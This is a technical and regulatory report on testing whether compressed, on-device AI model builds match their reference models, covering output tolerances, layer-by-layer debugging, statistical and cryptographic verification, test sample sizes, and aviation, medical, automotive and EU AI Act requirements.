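The basic test of behaviour is to run the reference model on a fixed set of inputs, store its outputs, and compare them with the device's outputs on the same inputs. The outputs can be final answers or the model's output probabilities. *Token Arena* (2026), which compares cloud services, uses 1,024 prompts and turns the difference in probabilities into a score out of 100. It calls a service "faithful" at 99.5 or above and "quantized or modified" below 95. A phone developer already knows the model is quantized, so they need limits that separate acceptable builds from faulty ones.

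Requiring identical output would reject almost every compressed build. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya compared replies from 8-bit and 16-bit versions of three models and found that only 8%, 35% and 7% were identical, even though the 8-bit versions showed no clear shift in how often they complied with harmful requests. Requiring an exact match is more useful when comparing two phones of the same type that run the same build with integer arithmetic. If their outputs differ on the same stored input, something is probably wrong with one of them.

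For other comparisons, the developer has to choose a tolerance:

1. Measure harmless variation by running the reference model on another processor or in another runtime, and by testing an 8-bit version.
2. Decide how large a difference would matter to users. Kaya, for example, treated a shift as negligible only if the data showed that it was smaller than 5 percentage points.
3. Set the limit between the two.
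4. Introduce known faults, such as swapped colours, and check that the test catches them.

Sometimes harmless variation is larger than the difference that matters. For example, two correct solutions to a mathematics problem may share few sentences. The developer then has to compare something less sensitive to wording, such as the final answer.

### Comparing the layers

A difference in the final answer does not show where the fault is. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXRAY*, describe a tool that helps developers find it. The app records its inputs, the results of preparing them and the output of each layer. The tool then runs the same data through a correct version on a workstation and compares the two records. For each layer it calculates:

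normalised error = root-mean-square error / (largest output − smallest output)

If a layer's outputs range from 0 to 6 and the typical error is 0.3, the normalised error is 5%. Rounding normally causes some error, so the developer looks for a sudden jump. A jump at the start points to the code that prepares the input, and one at a later layer points to that layer.

Qiu and colleagues introduced four common input faults, one at a time, into apps that classify pictures:

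| Fault | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% |
| Wrong brightness scale | Up to 20% |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

None of these faults causes an error message, but the tool can check for each one directly. For example, if the two inputs differ but match after the tool swaps red and blue in one of them, it reports that the colours are in the wrong order.

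It also found two faults in TensorFlow Lite that its developers had not known about. An 8-bit version of the image classifier MobileNet v2 scored 0% on a Pixel 4 phone, and the error jumped at the second layer. The model worked with the slower, simpler version of each operation that TensorFlow Lite includes for debugging, so the fault was in the fast code for that type of layer, a depthwise convolution. MobileNet v3 scored 0% even with the simple code. Its errors peaked at the layers that average neighbouring values, which v2 does not have.

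Basic logging added at most 3 ms per picture, but recording every layer of an 8-bit model took 14 to 70 seconds and up to 177 MB of storage, so recording every layer is suited to development, not to phones in daily use. It may also be hard to do on an NPU, because the compiler fuses neighbouring operations and this removes some intermediate results. Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy with pictures from the phone's storage, so their results do not cover camera faults.

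### Comparing distributions of answers

When replies are sampled randomly, a single pair may differ by chance, so a tester can ask each model the same question many times and compare how often each gives a particular answer. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" 60 times in 100 and the device answers "yes" 40 times in 100. If both had the same probability of answering "yes", a gap this large would occur about once in 200 tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a simple test of this kind and combines the results from many questions into one.

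Counting works for short answers, but long replies are almost never identical. *DiFR* (2025) describes two alternatives:

- Gao and colleagues measure how similar replies are within each model's set and between the two sets. If the models behave alike, replies from different models should be about as similar as replies from the same model. This test needs only the text.
- Zhu and colleagues take one reply from the model under test and about 100 from the reference model, and rank them by how probable the reference model finds them. If the two models are the same, the tested reply is equally likely to have any rank. This test also needs the reference model's probabilities.

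These tests often miss mild compression. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) found that none of three methods reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test from Gao and colleagues detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and changing the inference software could produce a false result.

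These tests are also better suited to a customer who suspects that a cloud service has secretly swapped its model than to a device developer. A compressed model has a different output distribution from its original, so a test with enough samples will eventually detect the difference, even if it is harmless. A developer who controls both versions can learn more by turning off random sampling and comparing their answers to the same prompts.

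### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A *proof of inference* is a file showing that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. Anyone can check it without trusting the device or its manufacturer. As *TinyMLOps* points out, the proof does not show that the output is right or that the input was genuine.

Such proofs have become practical for large models in data centres. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Across three models, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof was 135 MiB, and checking it took at least 19 seconds on one CPU core. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for each token. It processes about 111 tokens a second on one data-centre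 GPU, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and its proofs are about 19 MB each.

Published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), but none of these figures comes from a phone. Memory would be a problem on a phone. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) states that its own system needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter. A model with 3 billion parameters would therefore need 96 GB, compared with 1.5 GB for the model itself at 4 bits per parameter.

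Checking a sample of a model's computation is much faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all the intermediate results and then reveals only a sample for checking. The commitment took 5.8 ms, while a full proof for Llama-2-7B with an older system took 388 seconds. However, the check can miss a small alteration outside the sample.

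Proofs also bring back the problem that the model being run differs from the one tested. Solberg had to convert the 32-billion-parameter model to exact integer arithmetic, and the converted model's first choice of token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. The converted model is in effect another deployed build and needs its own evaluation. If a build gives exactly repeatable answers, an auditor who has the weights and the input can check an answer by running the build again, so a proof is worth producing mainly when the auditor cannot have the weights.

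### How many tests are enough

Suppose a developer wants to detect a net shift of 5 percentage points in how often a chat model refuses, and compression changes the label on 16% of prompts. Kaya's 4-bit versions changed between 8% and 18.5% in one setting, so 16% is realistic. Rearranging the formula from Zhuang and colleagues gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level:

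*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.16 / 0.05² ≈ 500

With 500 prompts, about 80 labels would change, roughly 52 in one direction and 28 in the other.

Each build needs its own test. Four versions of the model, five chips and three runtimes make 60 builds, so testing each with 500 prompts produces 30,000 replies. At 10 tokens a second, 500 replies of 128 tokens take just under two hours on one device, so the running time is manageable. But a person or a program must also label all 30,000 replies, and the developer has to repeat the process after each update.

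Testing 60 builds at the 5% level would also produce about three false alarms even if nothing were wrong. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% requires a stricter threshold for each build, which raises the number of prompts needed to about 1,100 per build, or 67,000 in total.

Failing to detect a shift does not prove that the build is equivalent. Singh recommends choosing an acceptable limit in advance and testing whether the shift is within it. For a limit of 5 points, with 16% of labels changed and a true shift of zero, Singh's formula gives 396 prompts. But the test has to show that the shift is both above −5 and below +5, and with 396 prompts it would do so only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 550 prompts.

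Detecting rare failures takes far more tests. If a build fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance of *n* clean runs is 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Testing 60 builds this way takes 180,000 runs. If one run fails, the developer needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim for that build. The inputs also have to resemble those the device will receive, because 3,000 clean runs on daylight pictures do not establish the failure rate at night.

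A short screen can remove badly broken builds first. Patodiya screened each file with 15 programming tasks, which took about 30 seconds, and then checked 66 files that had passed. All 66 worked, but by the same calculation, up to about 4% of passing files could still be broken. Screening all 60 builds would take only 900 tasks, but it would not detect a 5-point shift in refusals.

### Who can run the tests

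The maker has the best access because it holds the reference model, can record each layer's output and can build a test mode that feeds stored inputs to the device. But it has a commercial interest in the result. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None used a numerical limit for equivalence set in advance, and none was published with the individual answers for the tasks behind it, so outsiders could not check the claims.

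A regulator would need the reference outputs, the expected hashes and a way to feed inputs to the device. It should buy some of the devices in shops, so that the maker cannot choose them, and keep some test inputs secret, so that the maker cannot tune the model to them. It would also need to know that the reference outputs came from the model the maker evaluated. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove a benchmark result without revealing the weights. Such a proof would support the maker's claim about the model it covers, but the regulator would still have to test the build on the device.

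Outside researchers can do a lot of testing when a model's weights are public. Patodiya, an independent researcher, for example, tested an official library that had no documented functional tests. With a closed product, researchers may have only the inputs and outputs that any user has. They can still point several phones at the same picture, as Cidon and colleagues did, or save a model's replies before a system update and repeat the prompts afterwards. These comparisons can reveal a difference between devices or versions, but without the reference model, researchers cannot tell which device or version matches what the maker tested.

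## What regulators require to be tested on the device itself

Outsiders can test a closed product only in limited ways, so it matters what the law requires its manufacturer to test. Of the official rules below, only the European aviation guidance treats the reference model and the deployed build as separate things that both need testing. Medical and car rules cover the finished product, which contains the deployed build, but they don't specifically require a comparison with the reference model.

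| Rule | Must someone test the deployed build? | On the target device? | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation guidance | Yes, and compare it with the trained model | Yes, for part of the tests | Analyse the effect and repeat the affected tests |
| US medical device rules | Yes, as part of the finished device | Yes, or on an equivalent | Follow a pre-approved plan, or apply again if the change is significant |
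| UN car rules | Only through tests of certain vehicle functions | Yes, in the vehicle | Assess every update, and go back to the authority if it affects an approved function |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, as part of the system | Not specified | New assessment after a "substantial modification" |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No separate test of compressed versions | No | No separate test of compressed versions |
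| MLPerf, a voluntary benchmark | Yes, against the reference model's score | Yes | New run for each submission |

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in the EU. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, calls the deployed build the "inference model". EASA expects a manufacturer to:

1. document any pruning or quantization after training and assess its effect on the model's behaviour;
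2. test the trained model on data kept separate from the training data;
3. decide how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's;
4. check the effect of every conversion and optimisation step;
5. run the test data again on the inference model and explain any difference in the results;
6. test the inference model with noisy inputs and in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera;
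7. test it on the target hardware, and then again connected to the aircraft's other systems and sensors.

The manufacturer can do steps 5 and 6 on another computer if it analyses how that computer differs from the one in the aircraft, but it must do step 7 on the target hardware. EASA sets no numerical tolerance for step 3, so a manufacturer could propose a limit on average accuracy alone, and EASA would have to decide whether that was enough.

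According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the earlier approval does not carry over automatically if the manufacturer switches to another chip or changes its development software. The manufacturer has to work out which of these objectives the change affects.

EASA's guidance initially excludes models that keep learning in service and models at software levels A and B. Aviation software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA also notes that existing hardware guidance does not cover the peculiarities of GPUs and other AI accelerators, which would include NPUs.

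None of this is binding law yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and other AI techniques.

An international group of companies and authorities is writing a matching industry standard, ED-324. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will accept compliance with ED-324 as compliance with the coming rules. The standard's second phase covers implementation and verification on the target hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected a first release in mid-2026, limited to levels C and D, but a paper from August 2026 still describes the standard as in progress.

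The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved an approach for one low-risk neural network, which suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 focuses on the development process instead of on evaluating the deployed product. The agency expects manufacturers to show that the deployed system itself meets its requirements.

### Exact copies and error margins

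A manufacturer can avoid repeating every test if it shows that the trained model and its embedded version behave alike. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) tried the strictest standard, which requires outputs to be identical to the last bit. Their model estimates a helicopter's take-off weight from 14 flight measurements, because helicopters have no sensor for it. Its average error is 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, below the 3% limit.

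Eight of nine builds for two avionics processors, made with several compilers and number formats, matched the trained model on the test data. The ninth did not, because its compiler had combined multiplications and additions, which changed the rounding. Turning on strict arithmetic fixed this. Since the outputs matched, the trained model's accuracy on the test data also applies to the builds.

The researchers had designed the model for this purpose. They replaced its curved functions with straight lines that stop at 0 and 1, which take little computation and keep values within known limits. They also stored the weights separately from the program, so the manufacturer can retrain the model without reopening the code's approval, provided the new weights stay within set limits. The manufacturer still has to test the retrained model.

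An exact match takes a lot of work for models that were not designed for it, and it ties the manufacturer to one version of the training software. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) proposes an error margin instead. If no output on the device differs from the reference output by more than ε, the average absolute error can rise by at most ε. For another version of the weight model, the average absolute error was 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the limit for that error was 0.07, so each output could differ from the reference by up to 0.017.

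Other measures of accuracy had tighter limits, the strictest of which was 0.008. On the avionics chip, the largest difference was 0.0000007. In simulations on a server, a version with 16-bit integers passed, but versions with 12-bit and 10-bit integers failed.

However, the margin of 0.008 is too large. It comes from a formula for squared errors that uses the model's *bias*, its average error after overestimates and underestimates cancel. Suppose the reference model is 0.1 too high on one flight and 0.1 too low on another. The bias is zero and the mean squared error is 0.01. If the device moves each estimate 0.01 further from the true value, the mean squared error rises to 0.0121, but the formula allows for only 0.0101.

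Using the average absolute error instead of the bias corrects this and reduces the margin to about 0.003. The build on the avionics chip still passes easily, but the 16-bit floating-point version, whose largest difference was 0.003, becomes borderline.

### Medical devices

US quality rules for medical devices have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. They require manufacturers to validate a design on representative products, such as early production units or their equivalent. This requirement covers the software version that runs on the device, although it was not written with compressed models in mind.

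A manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a later change to its device could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets it get approval for certain changes in advance. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and can then make those changes without a new one, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

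A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose the maker of a breast-screening program like the one in Scotland wanted a plan for updates to the X-ray machines:

- **Planned change:** after an update, the maker may set the program's threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5.
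- **Method:** the maker tests the program on recent images from an updated machine, including a fixed number of confirmed cancers, and releases the new threshold only if the program still finds enough of them.
- **Impact:** the maker has a doctor review a sample of the cases that fall between the old and new thresholds.

This plan would cover raising the threshold from 0.27 to 0.43, as the Scottish program needed, but not a threshold of 0.6 or a new model. A plan could in principle also cover a change from 16-bit to 8-bit weights if the manufacturer specified the change and its acceptance test in advance. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

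The guidance is not binding. A plan covers only changes the manufacturer decides to make and cannot prevent a system update on a patient's phone.

### Cars

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, requires the manufacturer to keep a record of the software and hardware behind each approved function. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to check that it suits the vehicles that will receive it, and assess whether it affects an approved function or the vehicle's safety. If the update affects an approved function, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority, which can require new tests. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

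These requirements cover how the manufacturer manages updates. They do not set a minimum accuracy for a model or require a comparison between the trained model and the version in the car.

Other UN regulations require tests of what the car does. For automatic emergency braking, for example, testers drive the car towards a dummy vehicle or pedestrian on a track. This tests the deployed build with its real sensors, which most of the compression experiments do not. But a track test involves few runs. Thirty runs without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 10%.

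ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives car makers more specific guidance on AI safety, from data and requirements to testing and monitoring on the road. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla did not need government approval before sending v14 Lite to American owners.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as remote biometric identification and safety components of certain products, to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life. The provider must state that level in the instructions and test the system before sale against measures chosen in advance. Since the Act regulates the system as sold, the stated accuracy should be that of the deployed build. The provider's documentation must describe the hardware on which the system is meant to run, but the Act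 does not explicitly require a test on each kind of device.

The Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale. This is hard when the device keeps its inputs private and the correct answers are rarely available to check its outputs against, and the Act does not solve that problem.

A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. It is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. An unplanned switch from 8-bit to 4-bit weights could qualify if it made the system less accurate. The provider would have to test the 4-bit build to find out, so in practice even a harmless change needs some testing. An update to another company's camera software is harder to classify, because the AI system itself stays the same.

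These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. For aircraft and cars, the EU instead has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation and vehicle rules.

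Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate duties, mainly concerning documentation and copyright. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Compressing a model almost never takes enough computation to make a company responsible for the result as a new general-purpose model. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, so a phone model with 4 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Quantization-aware training on another 10 billion tokens would add a thousandth of that, and simple rounding far less. A company could therefore publish a 4-bit version that no longer refused most of the requests the original refused,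 without taking on that responsibility. The Act's stricter duties for the most powerful models, which include evaluating them for serious risks, normally start at 10²⁵ operations, about forty times the total for this phone model.

### What a benchmark threshold lets through

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, compares the speed of AI hardware. Unlike the medical and car rules, its rules require a direct comparison with the reference model. In the main category, companies may quantize the supplied model but not retrain it, and the resulting model must reach a minimum percentage of the reference model's accuracy on the machine they are testing. The minimum is usually 99%, or 99.9% for a stricter version of some tests. The phone benchmark has used 98% for image classification.

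Suppose a reference model labels 9,000 of 10,000 pictures correctly. These thresholds would allow:

| Threshold | Correct answers needed | Net loss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8,820 | 180 |
| 99% | 8,910 | 90 |
| 99.9% | 8,991 | 9 |

If 90 of the pictures show stairs and the reference model recognises them all, a build that misses all 90 still passes at 99%, as long as its other answers stay the same. Newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones, so a build that corrected all 1,000 of the reference model's errors could get 1,090 other pictures wrong and still pass.

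That is acceptable for MLPerf, which uses the threshold to stop companies from gaining speed by sacrificing too much accuracy. A safety rule would need additional limits, such as a minimum accuracy for each important category and a maximum share of answers that change from right to wrong. A manufacturer could include both limits in the tolerances that EASA asks for.

### Cost and delay

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, warn that manufacturers will have to certify the same model twice if Europe and the United States keep different rules. They say the cost could keep useful safety functions out of aircraft. They want both authorities to accept ED-324 and each other's findings. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports a similar concern about EASA's proposals, especially for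 companies with limited resources.

EASA (2026) replies that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. For example, if someone independently checks all of an AI tool's output, the tool may not need approval. But EASA will not accept a lower level of safety for products that use AI. The FDA's change plans address complaints about delay more directly, since the manufacturer does the regulatory work once for a series of updates.

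Running the tests often takes little time. The helicopter model has to produce an estimate in less than 1 millisecond, so all 2,110 test samples would take about two seconds on each build. Most of the work probably goes into writing the requirements, qualifying the tools and documenting the results. A regulator could therefore require a basic comparison on the device without imposing the full aviation process. Such a comparison would have caught obvious failures such as Parakeet's 100% error rate on a phone's NPU.

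### Products without a required test

Most AI on phones falls outside the rules that require testing. Photo search, keyboards and general chat apps are usually neither medical devices nor high-risk systems under the AI Act. Their developers may have to label AI-generated content or protect personal data, but they do not have to show that the compressed model works as well as the original. No one has to retest these apps when the phone's maker replaces the language model built into the operating system.

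The same is true of people who compress public models for others to download. Many of the compressed models may not get a functional test until a user happens to run one.
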